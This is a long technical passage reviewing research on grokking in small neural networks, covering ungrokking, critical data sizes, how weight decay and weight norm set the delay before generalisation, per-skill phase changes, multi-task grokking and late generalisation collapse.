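Varma and colleagues devised an experiment that helps distinguish the two. They trained a network on the complete table for addition modulo 113 until it used the rule, then continued training it on a small part of the table. If memorising that part requires smaller weights than keeping the rule, weight decay should push the network back towards memorisation. Test accuracy should then fall, which they call ungrokking, even though none of the training data contradicts the rule.

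The results matched the prediction. Training accuracy stayed at 100% on subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 examples, with ten seeds per size. Test accuracy fell to a low level on the smallest subsets and fell only partway on intermediate ones. Varma and colleagues found similar drops on many other arithmetic and permutation tasks, often to nearly zero.

In catastrophic forgetting, a familiar effect, a network loses an old skill while it learns a new one. This experiment had no new task, since the experimenters only removed examples. The result is also hard to explain with Liu and colleagues' theory. Correctly arranged positions satisfy the equations from any subset of the table, so their theory gives no reason for a network to move away from them. Ungrokking requires some pressure that makes the rule too inefficient to keep, and weight decay supplies it. Ungrokking is therefore some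 of the best evidence for the efficiency account, although Liu and colleagues worked out their theory for a different network and for ordinary addition.

Varma and colleagues also looked for networks that generalise only partially. Near the critical dataset size, neither circuit has much of an advantage, so a network might keep both and reach only middling test accuracy. Their theory allows this outcome, which they call semi-grokking, but doesn't require it. Because circuit efficiency varies between seeds, they trained 200 networks, using ten seeds at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. They chose sizes somewhat above their estimate of the threshold, hoping that a few seeds would produce evenly matched circuits. At least six of the 200 networks ended with clear partial generalisation, including one that settled at 83% test accuracy.

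Many other networks paused at a middling accuracy before it changed again. One network trained on 1,532 examples reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more, and then climbed to 100% as its weight norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect that it had found a more efficient version of the rule. They picked this run by hand for closer study, so it shows only that such pauses occur, and their explanation remains a guess.

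The same experiments are evidence against a single critical dataset size. One network starting from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach about 70% test accuracy, while networks that started with the rule kept about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone determined the outcome, the starting point wouldn't matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that their threshold is "an oversimplified concept", because initialisation and training history affect which circuits a network learns. For modular addition, a range of roughly 800 to 2,000 examples is a safer estimate than a single number.

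### Does the threshold depend on weight decay?

In the toy model, the crossover at 1,000 examples doesn't depend on λ. Stronger decay increases the penalty on both solutions, but the more efficient one still has the smaller penalty. Varma and colleagues therefore predict that the critical dataset size doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some.

The result at modulus 53 seems to contradict them. The same 840 or so examples produced no generalisation at λ = 1 but grokking at λ = 5. Nanda and colleagues speculate that memorising a small table takes little weight, so stronger decay is needed to push the network towards the rule. On the efficiency account, this explanation can't be right, because if 840 examples were below the crossover, the rule would be the less efficient solution and raising λ would eliminate it first.

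The conflict disappears if 840 examples are above the crossover and the runs with λ = 1 simply ended too early. At λ = 5, decay removes 0.5% of every weight per step instead of 0.1%, so a network could make the same switch much sooner. Several results support this reading:

- The network with 1,532 examples modulo 113 needed about 18 million epochs to generalise fully. That is 450 times as long as Nanda and colleagues' runs, which had failed with 1,280 and 2,550 examples. Failing to generalise in 40,000 epochs is therefore weak evidence that the network prefers to memorise.
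- In the ungrokking experiments, the curves of test accuracy against subset size almost coincided for different strengths of weight decay. These networks already had the rule, so the experiment tested whether they kept it, and the time it takes to discover it didn't enter.
- Power and colleagues found that adding weight decay more than halved the data needed on the permutation table, compared with most other changes they tried. They counted only networks that generalised within 100,000 steps, so faster training would show up as a smaller data requirement.

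The ungrokking result is the most direct of these, but it has limits. On the additional tasks, Varma and colleagues report that the transition was independent of weight decay for "most" datasets, but not all. The mismatch between their theory and AdamW also matters here. And none of these experiments took a network that already had the rule at modulus 53, continued training it on 840 pairs at λ = 1, and checked whether test accuracy held. If accuracy fell, Nanda and colleagues' explanation would be more plausible.

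On present evidence, λ mostly affects whether a network learns the rule in the time allowed, while the amount of training data mostly determines whether the rule can fit the data with smaller weights than memorization needs. Any published "minimum data for grokking" should therefore include the training length and λ.

### Critical data sizes for text

Zhu and colleagues tried to apply the idea to language. They define the critical data size as the smallest training-set size at which a model fits its training data and reaches a chosen test accuracy. Unlike Varma and colleagues' definition, this one doesn't compare two circuits, and it depends on how long the experimenters train the model.

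For their main language task, they trained a one-layer transformer to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, using about 21,000 training reviews. To get grokking, they made all the starting weights ten times larger than usual and set λ to 0.01. The network fitted its training reviews early, but its test accuracy stayed near 50%, the level expected by chance. After about 350,000 steps, test accuracy jumped to about 87%.

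Test accuracy was only about 67% with smaller fractions of the reviews, and it rose gradually to about 80% as the training set grew. Zhu and colleagues call this a smoother transition than in modular addition. They suggest that the messier representations involved in language and the larger dataset both contribute. This is consistent with Varma and colleagues' account of why modular addition has a sharp transition, which is that a network can solve the task with a rule that needs small weights or a lookup table that needs large ones, with nothing useful between them. Reviews have many partial rules, such as counting the word "awful", and a network can learn more of them as it sees more reviews.

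Training and test accuracy rose together when Zhu and colleagues used the full training set of about 352,000 Yelp reviews. Test accuracy lagged behind training accuracy when they cut the set to 10% of its size, although final test accuracy fell by only about 5%. They also found a change from slow to fast generalisation on a medical question-answering task with 6,500 examples, but accuracy fluctuated more during training.

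These results show that a text classifier can generalise late when its data are limited, but much of the delay comes from the inflated starting weights. With λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, decay alone takes about 230,000 steps to shrink a weight to a tenth of its size. A large part of the 350,000 steps may therefore have been spent shrinking the starting weights. Above the critical training-set size, the delay on IMDB stayed at around 400,000 steps as data were added, whereas in modular addition more data shortens it.

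The same doubt affects Zhu and colleagues' finding that larger models need more data. They varied the network's width from 16 to 256 units and its depth from two to six layers, and bigger networks did worse on small fractions of the IMDB reviews. They point out that large language models usually show the reverse, making better use of the same data as they grow. But when every weight is multiplied by ten, a wider network also begins with a larger weight norm, which has further to shrink. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the bigger networks needed more data or more training time.

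## What sets the length of the delay

In Zhu and colleagues' film-review experiment, much of the delay was probably time spent shrinking oversized starting weights. Weight decay does this at a definite speed. Each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, so if no gradient opposes the decay, the weight norm after t steps is

‖w(t)‖ = (1 − ηλ)^t ‖w(0)‖ ≈ e^(−ηλt) ‖w(0)‖

The norm then halves every ln 2/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.001, that takes 693 steps at λ = 1 and 2,310 steps at λ = 0.3.

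A "decay time" is 1/(ηλ) steps, which is how long weight decay takes to shrink a weight to 37% of its size when no gradient acts on it. In the standard run, this is 1,000 steps. If weight decay alone determined the length of the delay, the delay would always last the same number of decay times, so halving either η or λ would double the number of steps.

The standard run starts to generalise after about ten decay times. The network finishes memorising by epoch 1,400, so the delay lasts more than eight decay times, long enough for weight decay alone to shrink weights about 5,000-fold. Decay alone can't fully explain the delay, because the training loss keeps rebuilding the weights the network needs to fit the training data. The rotation algorithm also has to grow from almost nothing before it can take over.

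In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained 30 transformers on addition modulo 97, with the same η, λ and training fraction as the standard run. Of these, 29 reached 95% test accuracy within 25,000 steps. All 29 had fitted their training data by step 250, and by step 4,000 decay had shrunk what was left of the starting weights to 2% of their original size. But they reached 95% test accuracy anywhere between step 6,500 and step 21,000. Decay was equally strong in every run, so this threefold spread must come from differences between the random seeds.

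### A range of norms where networks generalise

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) explains the delay as the time the weight norm takes to shrink into the range where networks generalise well. To find this range, Liu et al. trained networks at many fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and recorded the training and test losses.

The training loss is L-shaped when plotted against the weight norm. It is high at small norms, then falls and stays near zero at all larger ones. The test loss is U-shaped, with its minimum near some norm w_c. Above w_c, many weight settings fit the training data but predict unseen examples badly.

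A network that starts with a norm w₀ well above w_c quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data. The gradient of the training loss is then almost zero, so only weight decay still moves the weights. The time to reach w_c is about

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηλ)

A network that starts at twice w_c takes 0.7 decay times to reach it, and one that starts at ten times w_c takes 2.3. So the delay grows slowly with the size of the starting weights, but cutting λ to a tenth makes the delay ten times longer.

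Liu and colleagues tested this with a small random "teacher" network. They trained a "student" network of the same shape on 100 of the teacher's outputs and counted an answer as correct if its error was below 0.01. Students whose weights started at half the usual size generalised quickly at every decay strength λ. Those whose weights started at twice the usual size failed to generalise without decay, grokked at λ = 0.03 and generalised sooner at λ = 1. Between λ = 0.03 and λ = 1, the time to fit the training data stayed the same, while the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to λ.

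Researchers also produced grokking on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on which networks normally generalise early. They cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the starting weights. The network fitted the images quickly, but its test accuracy improved much later. As in modular arithmetic, the time to generalise rose steeply as the training set shrank towards a critical size. On 1,000 film reviews, a network with starting weights six times their usual size overfitted within 100 steps and began to generalise after about 1,000, although the improvement was less abrupt.

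These experiments show that large starting weights can cause a delay. But networks that learn arithmetic grok from ordinary starting weights, so their delay needs another explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that w_c depends on how the network represents its inputs. If the representations of p numbers are in a useful order, the later layers have to distinguish only about p cases, whereas with arbitrary representations they must learn roughly p² separate pairs. The network's norm rises while it memorises with poor representations, and is then larger than necessary once the representations improve. Liu and colleagues almost eliminated grokking in arithmetic by holding the network at a small norm.

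This explanation is plausible, but it makes the formula for the delay less useful. The formula covers only the time the weights take to shrink, and under this explanation part of the delay is the time the network takes to find better representations.

### A theorem for very weak decay

The formula also treats the weights as free to shrink, when in fact they have to keep fitting the training data. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, work out what happens under that constraint. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

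dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

Here F is the training loss and ∇F is its gradient. They prove that, as λ approaches zero, training splits into two stages:

1. The weights first follow almost the same path as they would without decay, and converge to a point where the gradient of F is zero.
2. At times of order 1/λ, they start to drift through a connected set of such points, in the direction that reduces their norm fastest.

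In the second stage, weight decay pulls the weights straight towards zero. Part of that pull would raise the training loss, and the gradient of F cancels it. The rest points along the set of solutions and moves the weights at a speed proportional to λ, so the stage takes a time proportional to 1/λ. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η covers a time of about η, so the number of steps is proportional to 1/(ηλ).

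A made-up network with two weights, u and v, shows both the drift and its limits. Its output for an input x is uvx, and its only training example has input 1 and answer 1, so every pair of weights with uv = 1 fits the example. Suppose the first stage ends at u = 4 and v = 0.25, where the norm is about 4.0. With squared error, u² − v² then shrinks as e^(−2λt). After one decay time (1/λ), the weights are about 1.60 and 0.63, and after two they are about 1.08 and 0.93. They approach u = v = 1, where the norm is 1.41, the smallest that fits the example.

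The norm falls by almost two-thirds, but the test loss doesn't change, because every pair with uv = 1 computes the same function. Boursier and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't by itself imply a lower test loss, but they expect one in practice because smaller norms often go with better generalisation.

The theorem's three main assumptions are that the training loss is smooth, that the weights stay bounded when there is no decay, and that the solutions form a smooth surface, with the loss curving upwards in every direction away from it. The second assumption excludes classification tasks where a network can get every training answer right, because without decay its weights would keep growing, making its predictions more confident. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the standard run, which also uses AdamW instead of gradient flow. Boursier and colleagues checked their predictions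 on synthetic regression tasks, which fit the assumptions.

According to Mehendale and Chopra, Lyu and colleagues (2023) proved a related result for classification with homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the outputs by a fixed power of that constant. If such a network starts with large weights and trains with small decay, it behaves at first as if its internal features were fixed and only their combination could change. Late in training, it moves to a maximum-margin solution, which has the largest possible gap, for a given weight norm, between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score on the least certain training example. This is close to Varma and colleagues' most efficient circuit, since both ideas compare confidence at a given norm. As with Boursier and colleagues' theorem, whether the late solution predicts unseen examples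 better depends on the task.

### Why the generalising circuit grows slowly

A small λ slows the removal of the memorising solution, and it may also slow the growth of the generalising one. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) derives this for homogeneous networks trained with squared error and an L2 penalty.

After such a network has fitted its training data, weight decay keeps its outputs slightly short of their targets. The shortfall is greatest for patterns that the network represents weakly. Let Λ measure how easily changes to the weights alter the network's output along a given pattern. If Λ stays fixed, the fraction of the pattern missing from the output settles at

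Dλ/(Λ + Dλ)

Here D is the power that relates the outputs to the weights, and λ is on the same scale as the loss. With D = 2 and λ = 0.01, the network misses 2% of a pattern with Λ = 1 and 50% of a pattern with Λ = 0.02.

The remaining error keeps producing a gradient after training accuracy has reached 100%. In modular addition, this gradient can strengthen the wave-like patterns that the generalising solution needs. When λ is small compared with Λ, the remaining error is roughly proportional to λ, so the patterns grow at a rate proportional to λ and need a time proportional to 1/(ηλ). This part of the theory is less rigorous, because it follows one pattern at a time and assumes that the remaining error strengthens that pattern.

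Pracher and colleagues tested the predicted timing on 1,890 one-block transformers trained on addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 42 learning rates and 45 values of λ. They trained each network for 60,000 steps with plain gradient descent. For each network that grokked, they multiplied ηλ by the step at which test accuracy first reached 80%. The median was 0.92, a little less than one decay time.

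The median leaves out networks that were too slow to grok within 60,000 steps, which biases it downwards. All the networks used the same random seed and training set, so the experiment can't show how much the delay varies between seeds. The boundary between memorising and grokking provides a second check. Pracher and colleagues fitted it with ηλ ≈ 0.000017 over part of the grid. At that value, 60,000 steps is about one decay time.

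A larger sweep trained 7,560 simpler networks without attention for 24,000 steps each. The fitted boundary was ηλ ≈ 0.00011, or about 2.6 decay times. Both kinds of network roughly follow the inverse law, but with different constants, and the standard run's ten decay times are well above both.

We also can't identify the mechanism from the inverse law. Pracher and colleagues note that linear models with fixed features, which never form new circuits, can follow it too. Their better evidence comes from an intervention on 40 pairs of networks. The networks in each pair had the same starting weights and training data. For the first 3,000 steps, one of them had an extra penalty that made its outputs respond to weight changes like those of a network already trained on the task.

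The networks that had received the penalty reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. Both groups had the same η and λ, so the delay depends on how far the useful features have developed as well as on decay. But the penalty altered several patterns at once and may have helped in ways the theory doesn't describe.

### Holding the norm fixed

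*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports norms at grokking of about 49, 55 and 63 for λ = 3, 1 and 0.3. These values can't establish whether the norm affects the delay or only changes alongside it, so the paper adds a causal test.

The experimenters trained a small network without attention on addition modulo 59, using 40% of the pairs and λ = 1. When it trained freely, it grokked at a weight norm of about 54.6. They then repeated the runs from the same starting weights, but after memorisation they rescaled all the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6. The table gives the median number of steps to 90% test accuracy over 16 seeds per setting.

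| Norm held at | η = 0.001 | η = 0.002 | η = 0.004 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 (0.85 times) | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 54.6 (1.00 times) | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 (1.15 times) | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 (1.30 times) | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

Networks grokked at all four norms, so the norm doesn't have to shrink to one particular value first. But networks with a larger norm took much longer to grok. In a finer sweep, the delay grew exponentially with the norm up to 1.25 times the free norm, slightly more than doubling with each extra 10% of the free norm. At 1.30 times the free norm and η = 0.001, the median delay was almost 28,000 steps. The experimenters had earlier stopped such runs at 20,000 steps and concluded that a large norm prevents grokking.

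At least in this network, the norm must affect the delay in some way besides changing the effective learning rate, which is the size of each step relative to the weights. Going from the smallest norm to the largest made each step about 35% smaller relative to the weights, and at η = 0.001 it lengthened the delay 19-fold. Raising η from 0.001 to 0.008 made each step eight times larger relative to the weights but shortened the delay only 1.7 to 3.2 times. If the effective learning rate alone controlled grokking, as has been proposed, the change in η would have had the larger effect.

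Only a sustained change in the weight norm had much effect on the delay. After a single rescaling of the weights, the norm returned to its usual course as training continued, and the grokking time stayed within about 15% of normal. Starting with smaller weights didn't make grokking happen sooner either. This limits where the formula in *Omnigrok* applies, because in modular addition the network soon loses any advantage from a small starting norm.

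The size of the effect depends on the architecture. In a one-layer attention network, each extra 10% of norm made the delay almost five times as long. The effect was much weaker in a version with LayerNorm, an operation that rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size. With LayerNorm, larger weights in the earlier layers no longer produce larger signals, so the total norm is only weakly related to what the network computes. The standard run doesn't use LayerNorm.

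Holding the norm fixed also cancels almost all of the effect of weight decay, because the rescaling restores what decay removes. The test therefore separates the effect of the norm from that of decay, but it doesn't test the inverse law. The paper argues that the long delays at large norms can't simply be due to weaker regularisation, since no value of λ leads to norms of 63 to 71. However, that comparison covered only λ between 1 and 8, and the paper itself measured a norm of about 63 at λ = 0.3.

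At η = 0.001, holding the norm at 62.8 instead of 54.6 made the delay 3.3 times as long, the same factor that the inverse law predicts for cutting λ from 1 to 0.3. For λ = 3, the norm of 49 would divide the delay by about 2.2, whereas the inverse law predicts a factor of 3. This comparison is rough, and the close match at λ = 0.3 may be a coincidence. But weaker decay both makes the norm shrink more slowly and leaves the network with a larger norm, so ordinary training runs can't easily separate the two effects.

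### How closely the delay follows the inverse law

Mehendale and Chopra also trained a network without attention on addition modulo 97, using cross-entropy loss and AdamW. They used five seeds for each setting and recorded when test accuracy first reached 95%. The last column of the table shows their average times converted into decay times.

| η | λ | Steps to 95% test accuracy | Decay times (ηλt) |
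|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 94,500 (one seed of five) | 0.95 |
| 0.003 | 0.01 | 27,500 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,100 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 4,500 | 1.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 2,300 | 2.3 |

If the inverse law were exact, every row would have the same number of decay times. The law holds fairly well when only η changes, although four of the five seeds at η = 0.001 hadn't reached 95% after 100,000 steps. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* similarly reports that a tenfold change in η changed the grokking time sevenfold in free training at λ = 3.

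The law is less accurate when λ changes. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 should have cut the time from 10,100 steps to 1,010, but the time fell only to 2,300 steps. Raising λ to 0.3 or more stopped the network from learning at all.

One simple explanation is that part of the process doesn't depend on λ. A fixed 1,430 steps plus 87/λ steps gives 10,100 steps at λ = 0.01, about 4,300 at λ = 0.03 and 2,300 at λ = 0.1. This formula fits all three results, but a formula with two adjustable numbers can easily fit three points. The fixed part could include memorising the training data and the early growth of the generalising circuit. Raising η would speed up those processes too, which would explain why the law holds better for η than for λ.

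Nanda and colleagues' appendix on weight decay is inconsistent. The text and a figure caption state that less decay leads to slower grokking, but the listed times are about 3,000 epochs at λ = 0.3 and 20,000 at λ = 3, which would mean that less decay leads to faster grokking. The labels may be swapped, but until the appendix is corrected, those times aren't evidence for either direction.

The inverse law can also fail completely. Mehendale and Chopra trained a similar network with squared error instead of cross-entropy, at η = 0.001. It reached 95% test accuracy after about 12,700 steps at λ = 0.001 and 13,400 at λ = 0.1. The 12,700 steps at λ = 0.001 are about 0.013 decay times, so decay alone would have shrunk the weights by just over 1%. Something other than weight decay must set the delay in that network.

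Other changes to the same network had a far larger effect, with η and λ unchanged. The network's hidden units square their inputs. Replacing the squaring with the more common ReLU function, which sets negative inputs to zero, increased the time from 12,700 steps to 44,900. Writing the first weight matrix as a product of two trainable matrices reduced the time from about 12,500 steps to 1,700, even though the network could still represent the same functions.

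That second change matters for another possible explanation of the delay, which is that the network is simplifying its weights during the plateau. When a transformer groks, its weight matrices come to rely on fewer independent patterns. If this simplification causes the delay, limiting the number of patterns from the start should shorten it.

Mehendale and Chopra tested whether forcing this simplification early shortens the delay. They limited the number of patterns a matrix could hold by writing it as a product of two narrower ones, and compared each result with a product that had no such limit. In the transformer's main hidden layer, a limit of 32 patterns barely changed the average time to grok, which was 14,350 steps with the limit and 14,100 without it. Limits of 24 and 16 raised the average to more than 16,000 steps, and some networks no longer grokked, although the final solution needs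 only about 13 patterns. Limits on the matrix that represents the input numbers stopped 15 of 20 networks from grokking within 25,000 steps. The simplification therefore seems to be a result of grokking, and forcing it early doesn't shorten the wait.

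## Why one run can show several phase changes

Researchers who study grokking use "phase" to mean a stage of training, an abrupt fall in loss, or a region on a map of settings such as λ and training-set size. A region groups separate runs, so it can't explain why a single run changes several times. Stages and falls in loss occur within a run, but they needn't coincide. A network can pass from one stage to the next while its loss stays flat, and its loss can fall several times because it is learning several skills.

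### Three stages in the standard run

In the standard run, training loss falls near the start and test loss falls around epoch 10,000. To find out what changes in between, Nanda and colleagues used what they knew about the finished network, whose rule relies on only five of the 56 possible frequencies. At any earlier epoch, they could split the network's logits into waves and measure the loss with those five frequencies kept or removed:

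- Restricted loss keeps only a constant and the waves that depend on a + b at the five frequencies. It measures how well the rule's part of the network would do by itself.
- Excluded loss removes the five frequencies and keeps everything else. On the training set, it measures how well the network can answer without the rule.

Memorised answers should involve all the frequencies, so removing five of them should do little damage until the network starts to depend on the rule.

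| | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 0–1,400 | 1,400–9,400 | 9,400–14,000 |
| Training loss | falls quickly | flat | settles slightly lower |
| Test loss | high | high and flat | falls abruptly |
| Weight norm | rises to a peak | falls gradually | falls sharply |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |

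The first weight-norm entry comes from Varma and colleagues' near-copy of this run, where the norm peaked as training accuracy reached 100%.

During circuit formation, excluded loss rises but training loss doesn't, so the network is starting to rely on the rule for training answers it had already memorised. Restricted loss falls at the same time, so the rule is improving thousands of epochs before test loss changes.

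Test loss can stay high because the memorising part of the network still gives confident wrong answers on unseen pairs. Suppose that for one such pair the rule puts the right answer's logit 5 above all the others, while the memorising part adds 10 to the logit of one wrong answer. The loss is then about 5.0, compared with 4.7 from guessing and 0.56 from the rule alone. If the memorising part shrinks until it adds only 2, the loss drops to 0.59 without any change in the rule.

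Nanda and colleagues' evidence that weight decay drives the two later stages is partly indirect. They infer from the falling weight norm that decay probably causes the circuit to form and then removes the memorising weights. The length of cleanup is consistent with this. It lasts 4,600 epochs, or 4.6 decay times, which is long enough for decay to shrink a weight to about 1% of its size if no gradient maintains it. The weights for the input numbers and the answers also become concentrated on a few frequencies much faster during cleanup than before it.

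When the network was trained without weight decay, it never grokked in the run shown and its excluded loss never rose, so it apparently never built the rule. This is stronger evidence about decay's role in circuit formation, because the experimenters changed the decay instead of only observing the weight norm. It can't show what decay does during cleanup, since that network had no rule to switch to. Turning decay off at epoch 9,400 would test its role in cleanup more directly.

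Researchers can use the two measures to track progress only in hindsight, because they learn which frequencies matter once training has finished, and different seeds lead to different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when test loss will fall. Their four repeat runs went through the same three stages, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied between runs.

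### One fall for each skill

Modular addition needs only one rule, which is why the standard run has a single late fall in test loss. Five-digit addition has six output tokens, one for each digit of the sum, and the usual loss curve shows their average. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on fresh pairs of numbers at every step and plotted the tokens separately, each token had its own phase change. The loss on the first token, the leading digit, began to fall around step 150, and the loss on the second began to fall around step 270. The second change isn't visible in the average curve because it overlaps with the end of the first.

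Averaging the loss over six tokens makes each phase change look small. The sum of two five-digit numbers is below 200,000, so its leading digit is 0 or 1, and guessing it gives a loss of about 0.69. Guessing any other digit gives about 2.30. Learning the leading digit perfectly therefore lowers the average by only about 0.12, and learning any other digit perfectly lowers it by about 0.38.

The order is surprising, since the last digit needs no carry and looks easiest. One possible reason is that the leading digits of the two inputs are enough to get the leading digit of the sum right about 95% of the time. The network could lower that part of the loss before learning to carry.

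The skip-trigram task requires ten skills, one for each number from 10 to 19 that the network has to pick out. Nanda and Lieberum found a separate phase change for each skill. The average loss falls sharply only once. Nanda and colleagues attribute this fall to the network learning all ten skills, so the separate changes presumably happen close together.

Nanda and colleagues speculate that the loss on a single skill falls abruptly because a circuit often has several parts that are useful only together. For example, a network can use two parts to continue a repeated sequence of random numbers. One part records which number came before each position, and the other uses that record to find an earlier copy of the current number and output what followed it. Because the numbers are random, knowing the previous one doesn't help by itself. As each part improves, the gradient that improves the other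 gets stronger, and learning speeds up.

A made-up circuit with two weights, u and v, behaves this way. Its output is uv, its target is 1, and its loss is (1 − uv)²/2. Under gradient flow, u grows at the rate v(1 − uv) and v at the rate u(1 − uv), so while both are small, both grow slowly. If they start out equal, the output p = uv follows

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)

The result is an S-shaped curve. An output that starts at 0.0001 reaches one half at t = 4.6, while one that starts at 0.00000001 reaches it at t = 9.2. At t = 7, the first has reached 0.99 and the second only 0.01. A network containing both circuits would show two separate falls in loss, even without weight decay or a shortage of data.

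When every example is new, training loss and test loss fall together at each phase change. Limited data and weight decay separate the two losses, as in the runs with 700 fixed sums and 512 fixed sequences.

Some abrupt changes don't correspond to a new skill. Nanda and colleagues' two-layer transformers often went through "slingshots", in which the loss suddenly jumps and then recovers. They suspect slingshots come from the way optimisers such as Adam handle gradients of very different sizes. They produced slingshots in a one-layer network by calculating the loss less precisely, which rounds many gradients to zero. Many of their one-layer networks grokked without slingshots.

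### Several tasks in one network

If each skill can have its own phase change, a network that learns several operations might grok them at different times. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, tested this with two-layer transformers in which the operations share everything except the output layer. One version learned addition and multiplication modulo 97, and the other also learned x² + y². Xu trained each network on half of the possible pairs with AdamW and η = 0.001, using three seeds per setting. The table gives the step at which test accuracy reached 90%.

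| λ | Two tasks, average | Three tasks, range over tasks and seeds | Three tasks, gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,200 | 12,300–30,500 | 1,600–12,600 |
| 0.5 | 16,200 | 24,300–27,000 | 700–2,200 |
| 0.3 | 28,400 | 47,800–62,400 | 0–1,700 |
| 0.2 | 45,100 | 69,100–90,000 | 300–7,000 |
| 0.1 | 98,400 | 145,900–232,400 | 3,400–7,100 |
| 0 | none | none | – |

The two-task networks grokked both operations at almost the same time. Xu reports that multiplication consistently came first, but for λ of 0.2 or more its average lead was only 67 to 200 steps, and Xu saved checkpoints only every 100 or 200 steps. At λ = 0.1, the published averages put addition first by 866 steps, which contradicts the text, where Xu mentions only one seed in which addition led, by 100 steps.

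With three tasks, the grokking times separated clearly at λ = 1. In one run, multiplication reached 90% at step 17,900, the sum of squares at 24,800 and addition at 30,500. The other two seeds gave the same order with smaller gaps. Weaker decay delayed all three tasks, but the gap between the first and last fell from 12–41% of the time to grok all three at λ = 1 to only 2–4% at λ = 0.1. The order was no longer consistent at λ = 0.3 and below.

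The two-task delays roughly follow the inverse law. They last eight to ten decay times for λ from 0.1 to 0.5, and about 13 at λ = 1. The three-task times are less precise. A second set of runs at λ = 0.1 averaged about 152,000 steps, compared with about 180,000 for the runs in the table.

Xu concludes that the tasks don't need separate circuits or transitions, because the shared attention weights follow a single path and each task becomes solvable at a different point along it. But a network's shared weights follow a single path whether it builds one circuit or three. A measure of how poorly two of the attention matrices align gives more useful evidence. In the run with the widest gaps, this misalignment peaked at step 17,600, just before multiplication generalised but 12,900 steps before addition did. One shared change may have prepared the network for all three tasks, but that wouldn't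 explain why addition took so much longer.

The order is also hard to explain. Xu suggests that the sum of squares follows multiplication because the two share some structure, while addition is algebraically distinct. But multiplication modulo 97 should be nearly the same task as addition for the network, just as division is nearly the same as subtraction, so there is no obvious reason for multiplication to be easier.

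### Losing the rule after learning it

A network can also change abruptly after it has generalised. Nanda and Lieberum trained the standard network for 50,000 epochs and noticed a small change near epoch 43,000. Training loss fell, as did the loss for the part of the network that implements the rule, but test loss rose. The network also began to attend to the "=" position, which it had previously ignored. They couldn't explain the change, and analysed the network as it was before that point.

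Much longer training can undo most of the improvement. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a small network on 1,000 MNIST images for ten million steps, without weight decay and with starting weights eight times their usual size. Test accuracy rose after about 100,000 steps, peaked around one million, and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. That is still above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, although their abstract describes a collapse to chance. They call the decline "anti-grokking" and first reported it in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025). They also report a late collapse in a transformer trained on modular addition.

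In anti-grokking, unlike ungrokking, the training set stays the same. The MNIST network was also trained without weight decay, so the theory of circuit efficiency does not explain why it would lose its generalising solution.

When Prakash and Martin trained the MNIST network with λ = 0.01, its test accuracy dropped only slightly. But weight decay doesn't always prevent a late collapse. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trained four-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 for 20,000 epochs, using five seeds at each of four decay strengths. At the end of training, all five networks still generalised with λ = 0.1, four with λ = 0.5, three with λ = 1 and four with λ = 2. In the run Verma examined most closely, with λ = 1, test accuracy fell to 46%.

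Verma reports that the collapses concentrate at higher λ, but four collapses in 20 runs are too few to establish a trend. If decay made no difference, all four would fall outside the λ = 0.1 group about 28% of the time. Verma's results don't contradict Prakash and Martin's, because decay removed 0.0005% of each weight per step in their MNIST run and between 0.01% and 0.2% in Verma's runs. The tasks and networks were also different.

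Verma's closely studied run also changed internally several times while test accuracy was still high. Each layer had eight attention heads, which control how much the network uses each input position. The heads' attention patterns became nearly identical around the time of grokking, then diverged, converged and diverged again. They were nearly identical once more when accuracy collapsed. A test-accuracy curve would show only the grokking and the collapse.

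The two teams disagree over whether the collapse can be detected from the weights themselves. Prakash and Martin rely mainly on eigenvalues they call "correlation traps". They shuffle the entries of a weight matrix W and calculate the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, where N is the number of rows. Shuffling destroys any pattern in how the entries are arranged, so the eigenvalues should stay below a limit that random matrix theory predicts. A trap is an eigenvalue far above that limit, and it has to come from the values of the entries, for example because their average is far from zero. In a 200 × 200 matrix whose entries have variance 1, the limit is 4, and raising the average entry from 0 to 0.3 produces an eigenvalue of about 20.

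In the MNIST network, traps appeared only in the last stage. Without weight decay, the first layer had 7.5 traps on average, compared with two when λ was 0.01. A follow-up, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), finds that traps also accompany the loss of generalisation in GPT-2-style networks.

Their second sign is an exponent, α, that describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rarer with size in the unshuffled matrix. In their theory, 2 is the ideal value and anything lower indicates overfitting. In the MNIST network, the average α was 2.9 near peak test accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse. In the modular addition network, however, α rose above 2 during the collapse. Prakash and Martin consider α the weaker sign and note that it is hard to estimate reliably for that network.

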